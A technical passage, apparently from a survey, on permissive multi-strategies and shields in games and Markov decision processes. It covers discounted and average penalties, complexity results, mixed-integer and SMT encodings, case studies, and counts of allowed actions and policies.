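Blocking a move at the start may exclude far more than blocking one near the end. Bouyer and colleagues therefore also consider discounted penalties, in which the penalty at step i is multiplied by λ^i, for some λ between 0 and 1. With λ = 0.9, blocking a move of weight 10 adds a penalty of 10 at the start and about 3.5 after ten steps. A mean penalty instead divides the undiscounted total by the length of the play.

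In both versions, blocking a move later lowers the penalty, so an optimal multi-strategy may not exist. In the smallest example, the controller has one position with two moves, a loop back to the same position and an exit to the goal. Blocking either move adds a penalty of 1, before discounting. If the controller never blocks anything, the penalty is zero, but the play can loop forever, so the multi-strategy is not winning. If it blocks the loop after n steps, it wins with a discounted penalty of λⁿ, and waiting one more step always lowers that penalty. Winning multi-strategies can therefore have penalties arbitrarily close to zero, but none has a penalty of exactly zero.

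In other games an optimal multi-strategy exists but needs memory. Suppose the play first branches to one of two positions. At one, the controller has to block a losing move of weight 2 at once, so no controller can have a worst-case penalty below 2λ. At the other, it has to block a loop of weight 3 sooner or later. A memoryless controller has to block the loop at once, which raises its worst-case penalty to 3λ. A controller with memory can achieve the minimum of 2λ by leaving the loop open until the discounted penalty for blocking it is at most 2λ. With λ = 0.9, it has to wait until the discount factor is 0.9⁵, when the penalty for blocking the loop is about 1.77 and 2λ is 1.8.

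For discounted penalties, two memoryless multi-strategies are enough to come within any tolerance ε of the best value. The controller starts with one that minimizes the penalty while keeping the goal within reach, without necessarily reaching it. After k steps, it switches to one that leads to the goal. If the second multi-strategy has a total penalty of C, the switch adds at most λᵏ·C, which is below ε for large enough k. The same construction works for mean penalties if the controller can win from every position.

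These problems are harder to solve than the one with plain sums. Bouyer and colleagues prove that deciding whether the controller can get its penalty below a given threshold, or arbitrarily close to it, is in both NP and coNP. A problem is in NP if every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check quickly, and in coNP if every "no" has one. Here the proof of a "yes" is a list of the allowed moves at each position. The proof of a "no" is a strategy for the environment, which can be given as a ranking of the positions. Whichever set the controller allows, the environment picks the position in it that ranks worst for the controller, so the proof doesn't have to list a separate answer to each of the exponentially many possible sets. The results for discounted penalties also hold for a safety objective, which is the usual case for a shield.

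### Penalties for plays that never end

Under a safety or liveness objective, the play goes on forever, and the sum of the penalties is often infinite. *Measuring Permissiveness in Parity Games* (Bouyer, Markey and colleagues, 2011) therefore uses the average penalty per step. For a play that meets the parity condition, the penalty is the limit of this average or, if the average never settles, the highest value it keeps returning close to. A play that violates the condition has an infinite penalty. The penalty of a multi-strategy is again that of its worst play.

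For the grid with the pit, we set every weight to one and count only the robot's own moves as steps. The table with 14 allowed actions has an average penalty of 1, because the robot might stay in the start cell, where the shield blocks "east" at every step. The shield that allows only "stay" has an average penalty of 2 from the start cell. The average also lets us rank two shields that we could not rank by comparing plays. Removing "south" in the top-middle cell leaves the average penalty at 1, but removing "west" at the charger instead raises it to 2, because a robot at the charger then has to stay there with two moves blocked.

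So the first of these shields is the more permissive by this measure. But it ties with the original table, even though the table allows an additional move, because an extra block changes the average only if it makes the worst long-run behaviour worse.

With the average penalty, the machine that has to settle in production no longer has an endless series of better and better strategies. The strategy σₖ allows at most k returns to testing. If the machine uses them up, the strategy has to block the move to testing at every later step, so the average penalty is 1 for every k. No winning strategy can do better, because if a strategy always unblocked the move again at some later time, the machine could keep returning to testing forever. So σ₀ and σ₁₀₀₀₀₀₀ are both optimal, although the first allows no returns and the second allows a million.

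### Why an optimum exists, and why it may need infinite memory

Bouyer and colleagues prove that every parity game with average penalties has an optimal multi-strategy by translating it into a mean-payoff parity game, in which the controller has to satisfy the parity condition and get as high an average reward as possible. As in the 2009 translation, each set of allowed moves becomes a single move. Its reward is minus twice the total weight of the moves it blocks, because each step of the original game takes two steps in the new one. The intermediate positions have the largest number in the game, so they do not change the smallest number that recurs. The best average reward in the new game is the negative of the least average penalty in the old one.

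An optimal strategy for the controller always exists in a mean-payoff parity game, but it may need infinite memory. Imagine that a robot earns one unit for every step at its workbench and also has to visit a charger again and again. Each visit costs it at least one unpaid step. If it never works for more than m steps between visits, its average reward is at most

m/(m + 1)

which is below 1 for every m. With finite memory, there is always some such limit m, because the robot cannot count further than its memory allows. To reach an average of exactly 1, it has to work for longer and longer periods, for example 10 steps, then 20, then 30. The charger still gets infinitely many visits, but they take up a share of the time that shrinks to zero.

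The version with penalties has the same structure. In another example from the 2011 paper, the controller has to block a loop from time to time to force a visit to a position numbered 0. Each block incurs a penalty of 2. If the controller blocks the loop once every k moves, the average penalty is roughly 2/k. If it lets k grow after each visit, the average penalty is 0, the best possible value.

An optimum exists here but not in the game with one loop and an exit. In that game the controller had to stop delaying at some point to reach the goal, whereas under a recurring objective it can make every delay longer than the last and still succeed. A designer who cannot build infinite memory can fix k at 100 and accept an average penalty of about 0.02. A larger k always scores better, however long the robot goes without a visit, so a designer who wants to limit that time has to add a deadline to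 the specification.

Players don't need infinite memory when the objective only requires the play to visit certain bad positions finitely often. Bouyer and colleagues prove that both players then have memoryless optimal strategies in the game with average rewards. The controller has no recurring task that it could gain from postponing.

### How hard the average penalty is to compute

The translation again produces an exponentially large game. To show that the problem is in NP and coNP, the 2011 paper replaces it with a compact one, which works like an interview:

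1. At each of its positions, the controller goes through the available moves one at a time and decides whether to allow or block each one. It may not block them all.
2. Whenever the controller allows a move, the environment decides whether to make it the current candidate. A new candidate replaces the old one.
3. After the last move on the list, the play continues with the current candidate.

Having to decide this early does not put the environment at a disadvantage. It has an optimal strategy that ranks the moves, so it accepts a new candidate only if that move ranks higher than the current one. If no position has more than k moves, this procedure adds on the order of k² positions for each original one, whereas a position can have up to 2ᵏ − 1 nonempty sets of moves.

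The paper gives a recursive algorithm for computing the penalties. If the smallest number in the game is even, the algorithm solves the game once without the parity condition. It also solves the part of the game in which the controller cannot force a visit to that number. The highest penalty in the two solutions is the correct value for every position from which the environment can force the play to a position with that value. The algorithm removes these positions and repeats the procedure on the rest. If the smallest number is odd, the players swap roles and the algorithm uses the lowest penalty instead of the highest. With the prefix trick from 2009, the algorithm doesn't have to list the sets of allowed moves.

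The running time is of order n^(d+3)·m·W for a game with n positions, m edges, d different numbers and a largest weight of W. If every weight is one, the penalty is the average number of blocked moves, and the running time is polynomial for fixed d. In 2018, Daviaud, Jurdziński and Lazić found an algorithm for mean-payoff parity games whose running time grows much more slowly with d.

*A Polynomial Algorithm for Stochastic Mean-Payoff Games* (2026) gives a polynomial-time algorithm for mean-payoff games with a fixed number of chance positions, including games with none. Combined with the interview translation, it computes the least average penalty in polynomial time when there is no parity condition. Parity games without penalties also translate into mean-payoff games, so the algorithm also settles the long-open question of whether they can be solved in polynomial time.

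### Travel costs, other players and clocks

Leaving more moves open often makes the worst-case route slower. Brihaye and Goeminne's *Multi-weighted Reachability Games and Their Application to Permissiveness* gives every edge both a travel cost and a penalty for blocking it. In one example, the controller can guarantee a travel cost of 6, but only with a penalty of 12, most of it for blocking a slow detour near the end. If the controller leaves the detour open, the penalty falls to 2 and the worst-case travel cost rises to 16.

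A designer can deal with this by ranking the two quantities in advance, for example by asking for the least penalty among the fastest multi-strategies. Deciding whether a multi-strategy can achieve a given pair of values is then in NP. Without a ranking, the designer needs the whole list of best compromises, and the problem is harder. Brihaye and Goeminne prove that deciding whether some multi-strategy keeps the cost below x and the penalty below y is PSPACE-complete. It is therefore among the hardest problems solvable with polynomial memory, and nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for any of these. Sorting the successors no longer helps, because one may be better on cost and another on penalty. The controller may also have to remember how much of each budget the play has already used.

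The environment does not always work against the controller. For example, several robots may share a building, each with its own target. Researchers then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player can gain by deviating alone. *Permissive Equilibria in Multiplayer Reachability Games* (Goeminne and Monmege, 2025) gives each player a multi-strategy and requires every combination of strategies that comply with these multi-strategies to be an equilibrium.

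This means a player can have a choice of moves only where all the allowed continuations reach the player's target or none of them do. Suppose instead that a multi-strategy allows two moves, and some play after one reaches the target while some play after the other does not. The player would then have a reason to prefer one of the moves, so at least one combination of strategies would not be an equilibrium.

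Goeminne and Monmege measure two penalties for each player. The main penalty is the highest total penalty for blocked moves along any play that the multi-strategies allow. The retaliation penalty is the highest total after someone deviates, when the others may have to block moves to make the deviation unprofitable. In one two-player example, an equilibrium has a main penalty of 2 for the first player. Allowing one more edge lowers this to 1, and the result is still an equilibrium because every allowed route takes that player to a target. Deciding whether a permissive equilibrium exists within given penalty limits takes only polynomial memory if the limits are not too large compared with the game.

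Controllers of real machines also need some freedom over timing. A strategy in a timed game may prescribe an action after exactly 0.5 seconds, but no physical device can be that precise. In *Permissive strategies in timed automata and games*, Bouyer, Fang and Markey (2015) let the controller choose an interval in which the action may happen, and the opponent picks the exact moment. The penalty is one divided by the length of the interval, so it is 2 for half a second, 10 for a tenth of a second, and infinite for an exact moment.

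Suppose a controller has to perform two actions within one second. It can allow the first at any time in the first half-second and the second at any time in what remains. In the worst case, the first action happens as late as possible, and the penalty is 2 + 2 = 4. If the controller reserves a quarter of a second for the first action, the worst-case penalty is 4 + 4/3, or about 5.3. An even split gives the lowest worst-case penalty, so a controller that minimizes this penalty spreads its tolerance over the whole run.

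The penalties add up over all the actions, so the measure favours short runs. Bouyer and colleagues consider this sensible because timing errors may accumulate. But the measure also penalises an action when the controller has blocked nothing safe, because the available interval is short. Since each interval belongs to one action, the penalty measures only the freedom to choose when to act, unlike the penalties in the earlier games, which measured the freedom to choose what to do. For systems with a single clock, the least penalty can be computed in polynomial time, and a memoryless strategy can come arbitrarily close to it.

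## What changes when the outcomes of actions are random?

On a game graph without probabilities, a multi-strategy either guarantees the goal or fails to. When the outcomes of actions are random, a specification can instead set a limit, such as a crash probability of at most 1% or an average of at most five moves. Dräger and colleagues extended penalties to such specifications in stochastic games, where the controller or the environment picks an action in each state and the next state is then drawn at random. An MDP is a stochastic game in which the environment never has a choice.

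The limit applies either to the probability of reaching certain target states or to the expected total reward. The reward can also represent time or energy spent. One method covers both cases, because the probability of reaching a target equals the expected reward of a robot that earns one unit when it arrives. A multi-strategy is now sound only if every strategy that complies with it stays within the limit. Dräger and colleagues consider only memoryless strategies and multi-strategies.

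### Static and dynamic penalties

The designer gives each action a in each controller state s a weight ψ(s, a), which may be zero. If a multi-strategy θ allows a fixed set of actions in each state, its local penalty in s is the total weight of the actions it blocks there:

pen_loc(θ, s) = Σ_{a ∉ θ(s)} ψ(s, a)

The static penalty adds up the local penalties of all controller states, counting each state once:

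pen_sta(θ) = Σ_s pen_loc(θ, s)

The dynamic penalty adds them up along a run s₀, s₁, s₂, …, so a state counts every time the run visits it. Environment states add nothing. Because chance makes the runs differ, the total is an expected value, for whichever compliant strategy σ and environment strategy π make it highest:

pen_dyn(θ) = sup_{σ, π} E[ Σ_i pen_loc(θ, s_i) ]

Without chance, this is the worst-play penalty that Bouyer and colleagues defined in 2009.

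In the example with two robots, the controlled robot must reach its target in at most five moves on average. The best deterministic multi-strategy allows south and east at the start, south in the eastern cell and east in the southern cell. It blocks only one move, north in the southern cell, and every move has a weight of 1, so its static penalty is 1. If the limit were 16 moves, the controller could allow that move as well, and the penalty would be 0.

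The dynamic penalty depends on how long the robot stays in the southern cell. A robot that goes south first needs 3.5 moves on average. If a failed move leaves it where it was, 2.5 of those moves are attempts to go east from the southern cell. The shield blocks north at each attempt, so the dynamic penalty is 2.5.

### What the totals leave out

The static penalty does not depend on how likely the robot is to visit a state, or even on whether the robot can reach it. In the hall with two doors, the static penalty is again 10 with both doors open and 1 with the right door blocked. With the right door blocked, the multi-strategy can allow all ten trapdoors at no risk, because no compliant robot can enter the rooms behind that door.

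In their experiments for *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning for MDPs*, Junges, Jansen and colleagues (2015) found that multi-strategies that scored as highly permissive often let the agent reach only a small part of the model. The solver could raise the score by allowing every action in the parts it had cut off. They concluded that a measure of permissiveness should count only states that the agent can reach. But when they tried to guide the solver towards keeping states reachable, it became drastically slower.

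The dynamic penalty counts only states that a run visits, but in this example it is also lower with the right door blocked, since a robot that uses that door passes all ten trapdoors. The two penalties lead to different choices if the robot passes only some of them. Suppose that the right door leads to one of ten rooms at random, that five of these have a trapdoor, and that every room has an exit to the goal. With both doors open, the static penalty is 5 and the dynamic penalty is 0.5. With the right door blocked, both are 1. Blocking the door therefore minimises the static penalty, while leaving it open minimises the dynamic penalty.

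Dynamic penalties suit tasks that end. On the grid with the pit, the table of 14 allowed actions has a static penalty of 3, but its dynamic penalty is infinite because the robot can stay in the start cell forever with "east" blocked at every step. In fact, every sound multi-strategy for the grid has an infinite dynamic penalty, because the robot can always reach a cell with a blocked action within one move. The dynamic penalty therefore cannot rank shields for this grid.

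Dräger and colleagues warn that penalties are only useful for comparing multi-strategies for the same model. A penalty of 2 is better than a penalty of 3, but either number may not mean anything by itself, because both depend on weights the designer chose to express which actions matter most.

### Actions that are safe only separately

In a safety game, a shield can check each action separately, but this no longer works when the specification allows some risk. Junges and colleagues give a small example in which the agent may reach a bad state with probability at most 0.3. The agent chooses between actions a and b in one state and between c and d in another. Choosing a and c leads to the bad state with probability 0.36, and the other three combinations are safe. Each of the four actions is therefore part of some safe policy, but a multi-strategy that allows all four also allows the unsafe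 combination of a and c.

The shield has to block either a or c. Both options are maximal, since neither can allow another action, and with equal weights they have the same static penalty. So this model has no greatest memoryless multi-strategy, even though it has only two choices. A shield with memory could wait to block c until the agent has chosen a, but Heck and colleagues show that memory does not resolve every such conflict.

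Listing all the conflicts is not practical either. For example, an agent may be in a corridor with 20 steps and a bad state at the end. At each step it can move fast, which always takes it forward, or slowly, which takes it forward half of the time and otherwise ends the run safely. The probability of reaching the bad state must be at most 0.5¹¹. The agent can then use nine fast moves but not ten, so each of the 184,756 sets of ten fast moves is a conflict. Junges and colleagues use corridors of this kind to prove that the number of minimal conflicts can grow exponentially with the number of states.

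### Blocking an action some of the time

A randomised multi-strategy draws a new set of allowed actions at every visit to a state s, and each set B has a probability θ(s)(B). In an example from Dräger and colleagues, the robot may go either east or south on half of its visits, only south on 30% of them and only east on the remaining 20%. Overall, it can then go south with any probability from 0.3 to 0.8. The local penalty becomes an average over the sets:

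pen_loc(θ, s) = Σ_B θ(s)(B) · Σ_{a ∉ B} ψ(s, a)

Dräger and colleagues prove that randomising a multi-strategy can lower its penalty. In their example, the controller chooses once between two actions. We can think of them as work, which earns one unit of reward, and rest, which earns none. The controller has to earn at least half a unit on average. Blocking rest has a weight of 1 and blocking work has a weight of 0. A deterministic multi-strategy has to block rest, because a controller that follows it could otherwise rest and earn nothing, so its penalty is 1. A randomised one can allow only work with probability one half and only rest otherwise. The controller then earns the required half unit on average, and the penalty is 0.5.

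Although the penalty in this example is lower, the controller never has a choice, because each draw leaves it a single action. A better multi-strategy would allow only the work action half of the time and both actions otherwise. Its penalty is also 0.5, and the controller still earns at least half a unit on average. The two penalties are equal because blocking work has a weight of 0. If that weight were also 1, the multi-strategy that never leaves a choice would have a penalty of 1.

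For the robot with a limit of five moves, randomising reduces the static penalty from 1 to 0.7. The multi-strategy blocks north in the southern cell with probability 0.7 and allows both north and east otherwise.

With static penalties, there may be no best randomised multi-strategy. Suppose a robot can wait or leave, and it earns one unit of reward when it leaves. Its expected reward must be at least 1, so it must eventually leave with probability 1. Blocking "wait" has a weight of 1. If the shield blocks "wait" with probability ε > 0 at each step, the robot eventually leaves with probability 1, and the static penalty is ε. A smaller ε always gives a lower penalty, but with ε = 0 the robot could wait forever.

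This delay does not lower the dynamic penalty. A robot that waits whenever it can stays for 1/ε steps on average, with a local penalty of ε at each step, so the expected total is 1 for every ε, the same as for a shield that blocks "wait" immediately. Dräger and colleagues left open whether a best randomised multi-strategy always exists for dynamic penalties. A best deterministic one exists for both kinds of penalty, because a finite model has only finitely many memoryless deterministic multi-strategies.

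A randomised multi-strategy never needs more than two sets of allowed actions in any state. For static penalties, one of the two can always contain the other, so the only randomness is whether the shield blocks some extra actions. For dynamic penalties, requiring one set to contain the other can raise the penalty, as another of the paper's examples shows. The controller faces two points in a row, where it can either continue or drop out, and it must reach the goal beyond them with a probability of at least 0.5. Blocking "drop out" has a weight of 1 and blocking "continue" is free.

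If the shield always allows "continue" and blocks "drop out" with probabilities p and q at the first and second points, it needs p·q ≥ 0.5. A controller that always continues then incurs a penalty of p + q, which is at least √2, or about 1.41. The shield can reduce this penalty to 1 by forcing the controller to drop out at the first point half of the time and forcing it to continue otherwise. The controller then incurs the penalty at the second point only half of the time. Again, the multi-strategy with the lowest penalty leaves the controller no choice.

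### Why the best multi-strategy is hard to find

For reachability games without chance, sorting the successors gave the least penalty in polynomial time. Dräger and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard when there is chance, for static and dynamic penalties and for deterministic and randomised multi-strategies. A polynomial-time algorithm for it would therefore give one for every problem in NP.

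The proof uses the knapsack problem, which is to decide whether some subset of n items has a total value of at least V and a total weight of at most W. In the simplest version, chance first picks one of n states, all equally likely. In state i the controller can either collect the value of item i as reward or do nothing, and the penalty for blocking "do nothing" is the weight of item i. The expected reward must be at least V/n. A compliant controller may do nothing wherever the shield allows it, so state i contributes to the guaranteed reward only if the shield blocks that option. A sound multi-strategy with a static penalty of at most W therefore exists exactly when the knapsack problem has a solution. Chance makes the problem hard because many different combinations of branches could add up to the required reward.

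For deterministic multi-strategies, the problem is also in NP, since a computer can quickly check a given list of allowed actions. For randomised ones, Dräger and colleagues show that polynomial memory is enough. This bound would be hard to improve, because a method for solving the problem would also solve the square-root-sum problem, which asks whether √x₁ + … + √xₙ is at most y. As of 2015, researchers had long tried and failed to show that the square-root-sum problem can be solved with less than polynomial memory.

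Square roots appear in the least penalty when the specification sets a lower bound on the product of two blocking probabilities. Suppose the shield blocks an action in one state with probability p and an action in another with probability q, and the specification requires p·q ≥ x. The static penalty p + q is lowest when both probabilities are √x, so the least penalty is 2√x. For a model with n such pairs and bounds x₁, …, xₙ, the least penalty is 2(√x₁ + … + √xₙ).

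### A mixed-integer program

Dräger and colleagues compute multi-strategies with mixed-integer linear programming. A solver for such programs minimises a linear expression subject to linear constraints, and some of the variables have to be whole numbers. They first convert the specification into a lower bound b on the expected reward, then scale the rewards so that no expected total reaches 1 and the penalties so that none except zero is below 1. For static penalties the program has five kinds of variables:

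| Variable | Values | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| y(s, a) | 0 or 1 | 1 if the multi-strategy allows action a in state s |
| x(s) | 0 to 1 | Expected reward that every compliant strategy earns from s, at the least |
| α(s) | 0 or 1 | 1 if x(s) is positive |
| β(s, a, t) | 0 or 1 | 1 if the program picks t as the outcome of a that leads towards a reward |
| γ(s) | 0 to 1 | A rank that has to fall on the way to a reward |

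The solver minimises

Σ_{s, a} ψ(s, a)·(1 − y(s, a)) − x(start)

The sum is the static penalty. The last term only breaks ties, in favour of the multi-strategy with the higher guaranteed reward, because the scaling keeps it smaller than any single penalty. The main constraints require that x(start) is at least b and that every controller state has at least one allowed action. They also require, for every controller state s and action a,

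x(s) ≤ Σ_t δ(s, a)(t)·x(t) + r(s, a) + (1 − y(s, a))

Here δ(s, a)(t) is the probability that action a leads from s to t, and r(s, a) is the immediate reward. If the multi-strategy allows a, the final bracket is zero, and x(s) cannot exceed the expected reward after a. This holds for every allowed action, so x(s) is at most the lowest of their expected rewards. If the multi-strategy blocks a, the bracket adds 1, and the constraint has no effect because x(s) never exceeds 1. The constraint for environment states omits the bracket because the shield cannot block the environment's actions.

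These constraints alone could give wrong values in a loop without rewards. Suppose the shield allows the waiting robot both to wait and to leave. The constraint for waiting becomes x(s) ≤ x(s), which is always true, so x(s) could be as high as the reward for leaving, although a robot that waits forever earns nothing. The variables α, β and γ prevent this. If x(s) is positive, every allowed action without an immediate reward must have an outcome with a lower rank. Waiting leads only back to s, so the solver has to block waiting or set x(s) to zero.

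For dynamic penalties, the program gets two more variables for each state. The local penalty ℓ(s) is the total weight of the blocked actions, and z(s) is the expected penalty from s onwards. The solver now minimises z(start), with a further constraint for each controller state and action:

z(s) ≥ ℓ(s) + Σ_t δ(s, a)(t)·z(t) − c·(1 − y(s, a))

The constant c switches the constraint off for blocked actions. It must be at least as large as any finite penalty that a deterministic multi-strategy can have. Dräger and colleagues derive a safe value, but for a model with ten states and a smallest probability of 0.1, it is about 10¹¹ times the largest local penalty. With a smaller c, the result is still sound but may not be the most permissive. Because the best dynamic penalty can be infinite, the procedure first checks with standard methods that a sound strategy exists. If one exists but the program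 has no solution, every sound deterministic multi-strategy has an infinite penalty.

Randomised multi-strategies do not fit into a linear program, because the constraints would multiply unknown probabilities by unknown rewards. Dräger and colleagues approximate them by allowing only multiples of 1/M as probabilities. They add a chance move with fixed probabilities before each choice, and the program assigns a set of actions to each outcome. For M = 10, four outcomes with probabilities 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1 are enough, because every multiple of a tenth is a sum of some of these. A large enough M brings the penalty as close as desired to that of any randomised multi-strategy.

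### Case studies

Dräger and colleagues tested the method on six types of model. The table lists the largest deterministic instance of each, with run times for the solver Gurobi, which was faster than CPLEX in most cases. The energy model appears twice because it has two specifications.

| Model and requirement | States | Least penalty | Time for one strategy | Time for multi-strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
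| Cloud: deploy services to preferred machines with probability 0.999 | 34,953 | 0.01 (dynamic) | 0.10 s | 4.73 s |
| Android app: keep the expected response time low | 23,137 | 0.0013 (static) | 0.93 s | 47.62 s |
| Energy use: user breaks the protocol with probability at most 0.1 | 62,245 | 52 (static) | 5.64 s | 19.40 s |
| Energy use: the same, at most 0.01 | 62,245 | 186 (static) | 0.04 s | 12.27 s |
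| Investor: earn 90% of the highest expected profit | 21,593 | 1 (static) | 2.20 s | 208.95 s |
| Team formation: complete a task with probability 0.9999 | 96,666 | 0.890 (dynamic) | 0.83 s | 3.84 s |
| Sensor network: agree with probability 0.9999 | 1,240 | 2 (static) | 0.05 s | 1.65 s |

Penalties are not comparable across rows, because the models use different weights. The exception is the two energy rows, which share a model. There, a tenfold stricter limit raises the penalty from 52 to 186. For the investor, a penalty of 1 means the shield blocks a single action. After buying shares immediately, the investor can act freely and still expect 90% of the highest possible profit. The low penalty for the cloud model means the shield restricts the controller only on unlikely runs. The Android multi-strategy always leaves a choice of at least two data sources, in case one fails.

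A multi-strategy takes longer to compute than a single strategy, and the number of states does not predict the time well. One investor model took over 50 times as long as a team model more than four times its size. Dräger and colleagues point to the number of actions in controller states, since each action adds a variable that must be 0 or 1. The choice of solver also mattered. CPLEX took 184.5 seconds on the largest team model and did not finish the larger investor model within five minutes. It also sometimes reported a multi-strategy as optimal when it was not. Both solvers find successively better multi-strategies as they run, so a designer with little time can stop early and use the best one found so far.

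The clearest result for randomised multi-strategies comes from the smallest Android model, which has 49 states. The least static penalty is 1.01 for deterministic multi-strategies. Randomising lowers it to 0.91 with M = 100, 0.905 with M = 200 and 0.903 with M = 300. These values fit 0.9 + 1/M, so the penalty seems to approach 0.9 without reaching it, just as the waiting robot's penalty approached zero.

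On the five larger models, the solver reached its five-minute time limit, so the penalties may not be the lowest possible. On an Android model with 481 states, the penalty fell from 19.13 to 12.27 with M = 100 and 9.12 with M = 200, but was 17.18 with M = 300. The increase must come from the time limit, because every multiple of 1/100 is also a multiple of 1/300.

### Logical constraints instead of penalties

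Junges and colleagues needed multi-strategies within which a robot could safely learn the costs of its actions. They replaced the mixed-integer program with an encoding for an SMT solver (short for "satisfiability modulo theories"), which looks for values that satisfy a mixture of logical and arithmetic conditions. The variable y(s, a) is now true or false, and p(s) is an upper bound on the probability of reaching a bad state from s. There are four conditions:

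1. At the start, p is at most the safety limit λ.
2. Every state has at least one allowed action.
3. In every bad state, p is 1.
4. If y(s, a) is true, then p(s) ≥ Σ_t δ(s, a)(t)·p(t).

The "if" in the last condition has the same effect as the term 1 − y(s, a) in the mixed-integer program. The encoding also needs no ranks to handle loops, because a loop can make p(s) higher than the true probability but never lower, so a solution is always safe.

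These conditions do not require as much freedom as possible, and the version of the Z3 solver that Junges and colleagues used could not maximise the number of allowed actions. Their prototype therefore adds actions to a safe multi-strategy until it can add no more. In the example with actions a, b, c and d, it would stop with either a or c blocked. The prototype took 5 seconds for a robot model with 823 states but 813 seconds for one with 625.

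The SMT encoding has the advantage that the solver can continue after a change instead of starting again. Once the robot has learned the best policy within one multi-strategy, adding a single condition excludes that policy, and the solver looks for another multi-strategy. Junges and colleagues prove that repeating this eventually covers all safe deterministic policies, though in the worst case the procedure has to go through them one at a time.

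### When the probabilities are uncertain

The methods so far assume that the designer knows the exact probability of every outcome. Huynh, Parker and Feng (2025), in *Optimization-Based Robust Permissive Synthesis for Interval MDPs*, replace each probability with an interval. Every compliant strategy must then satisfy the specification for all probabilities within the intervals. Their program maximises the number of allowed state-action pairs. This is the same as minimising the static penalty with every weight at 1, so the objective also counts actions in states that the multi-strategy has made unreachable.

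In one example, a robot has to reach a goal with a probability of at least 0.65. A fast action succeeds with a probability of about 0.78, and a medium one is safer but has to succeed twice. The multi-strategy can allow only the fast action if each probability may be off by up to 0.1, but it can allow both if the error is at most 0.05. Knowing the probabilities more precisely can therefore make a shield more permissive without changing the specification.

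The program needs a constraint for the worst combination of probabilities within the intervals. Listing every extreme combination provides one, but the number of combinations can grow exponentially with the number of possible outcomes of an action. Huynh and colleagues also give an encoding that uses linear programming duality to replace the list with constraints whose number grows only linearly. On an aircraft collision model with 640 states, this encoding reduced the number of constraints from 2.8 million to about 60,000 and the time from 145 seconds to 4.3. Listing the combinations was faster on the models in which actions have few outcomes.

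The experiments also show that the number of states has little effect on solving time. The faster encoding took 3.2 seconds on an obstacle course with 113,036 states, but 43 minutes on a vehicle model with 567 states. Nearly all states of the obstacle course have only one action, so its program has fewer than 100 more yes-or-no variables than states. The program for the vehicle model has almost three yes-or-no variables per state. In states with a choice of actions, the multi-strategies kept 74% of the actions on the obstacle course and 97% in the vehicle model, compared with 24% and 33% for a single policy.

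### Freedom without penalties

Other recent methods use neither penalties nor counts of actions. The strategy templates of Phalakarn and colleagues apply to stochastic games that the controller must win with probability 1. *Strategy Templates for Almost-Sure and Positive Winning of Stochastic Parity Games* (2024) also covers games in which any positive probability of winning is enough.

*Towards Actionable Strategy Certificates in Stochastic Parity Games* (2026) uses certificates that give each state a number, which must not rise on average. If the number is 1 in every bad state and never negative, its value in the starting state is an upper bound on the probability of ever reaching a bad state. The certificate is most permissive in a state where no available action raises the number on average, because the controller can then choose among the actions with any probabilities.

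In other states the certificate limits how often the controller may take a risk. Suppose it assigns 0.2 to the current state, a cautious action leads to states whose numbers average 0.1, and a risky action leads to states whose numbers average 0.5. The controller can then choose the risky action up to a quarter of the time, since 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.2. Assigning 1 to every state would make the certificate as permissive as possible, but it would then give no useful bound on the probability of reaching a bad state.

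## What can be counted besides penalties, and do the counts agree?

Unlike penalties, counts don't depend on weights that a designer has to choose. One can count the actions, policies or plays that a shield allows, or the times it overrules a particular agent. These counts often rank two shields differently, even when both shields are very small.

### Allowed actions

Let A(s) be the set of available actions in state s, and θ(s) the set that the shield allows there. The allowed-action ratio over all states is

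Σ_s |θ(s)| / Σ_s |A(s)|

For the grid with the pit, the ratio is 14/17, or 82%. For a given model, it ranks shields in the same order as the static penalty of Dräger and colleagues with every weight set to 1.

Like that penalty, the ratio includes unreachable states. Suppose again that two designers each remove one more action from the grid's table. The first removes "south" in the top-middle cell, and the second removes "west" at the charger. Both shields then allow 13 of the 17 actions. But without "south", the robot can no longer get from the start to the bottom-middle cell, which has three of the 13 allowed actions. If we count only reachable states, the first shield allows 10 of 13 actions, and the second still allows 13 of 17. The second shield therefore allows more actions, although its ratio is slightly lower (76% against 77%).

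A ratio over reachable states can fall when a shield becomes more permissive. Suppose a room has ten actions and the shield blocks only the one that leads through a door, so the ratio is 90%. The door leads to a second room, where only one of ten actions is safe. If the shield opens the door, the robot can still do everything it could before and can also enter the second room, but the ratio drops to 11/20, or 55%.

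One can also compute the ratio for each state separately. Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026), in *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, do this for teams and call the result "cardinality permissiveness". Each agent's score in a state is the number of actions it is allowed divided by the number available to it. Averaging such scores weights every state equally, whereas the ratio over all states gives more weight to states with more available actions.

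Adalat and colleagues warn against choosing a shield by this score. In a small example of theirs, two agents each choose 0 or 1, and the only unsafe outcome is that both choose 1. The team earns the most if the first agent chooses 1 and the second chooses 0. Because the agents act separately, every combination of their allowed actions must be safe. One solution lets the first agent choose freely and restricts the second to 0, which keeps the best outcome. The reverse solution restricts the first agent to 0, which rules out the best outcome. Yet in both cases one agent keeps all its actions, the other keeps half, and the team has two joint actions. Adalat and colleagues therefore choose among safe shields by the reward the team earns in training.

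### Allowed policies

A deterministic memoryless policy that complies with a shield picks one allowed action in each state. The number of such policies is the product

Π_s |θ(s)|

The grid's shield allows 2 × 3 × 3 × 4 × 2 = 144 of the 432 possible policies. Removing "south" in the top-middle cell leaves 108. Removing "west" at the charger leaves 72, because the charger has only two allowed actions and losing one halves the count. Since the count is a product, it is larger when the same number of allowed actions is spread evenly across states. For example, a shield that allows six actions in total across two states allows nine policies if each state has three actions, but only five if one state has five and the other has one.

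The product also counts policies separately when they always behave the same way. Of the 144 policies on the grid, 72 keep the robot in the start cell forever and differ only in what it would do elsewhere. *Average Controllability Measures for Solitaire Games* (Faella, 2016) studies how much control players have over games such as video poker. It avoids this problem by treating two strategies as the same if they give every possible course of the game the same probability.

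Even then, the number of strategies depends on how the modeller divides the world into states. In one of Faella's examples, a random move leads to one of two identical games, in each of which the player chooses whether to win or lose. The player has four strategies, although a single copy of the game would offer only two. Similarly, adding the time of day to a robot's state increases the number of policies even if the time doesn't affect the task.

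The number of policies also doesn't measure how good they are. Faella compares two games with 1,000 strategies each. In the first, one strategy always wins and the other 999 win half of the time. In the second, 999 always win and one wins half of the time. The gap between the best and worst strategies is the same in both games. A player who can find the best strategy always wins either game, but a player who picks one at random will almost certainly get a sure win in the second game and not in the first.

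### Allowed plays

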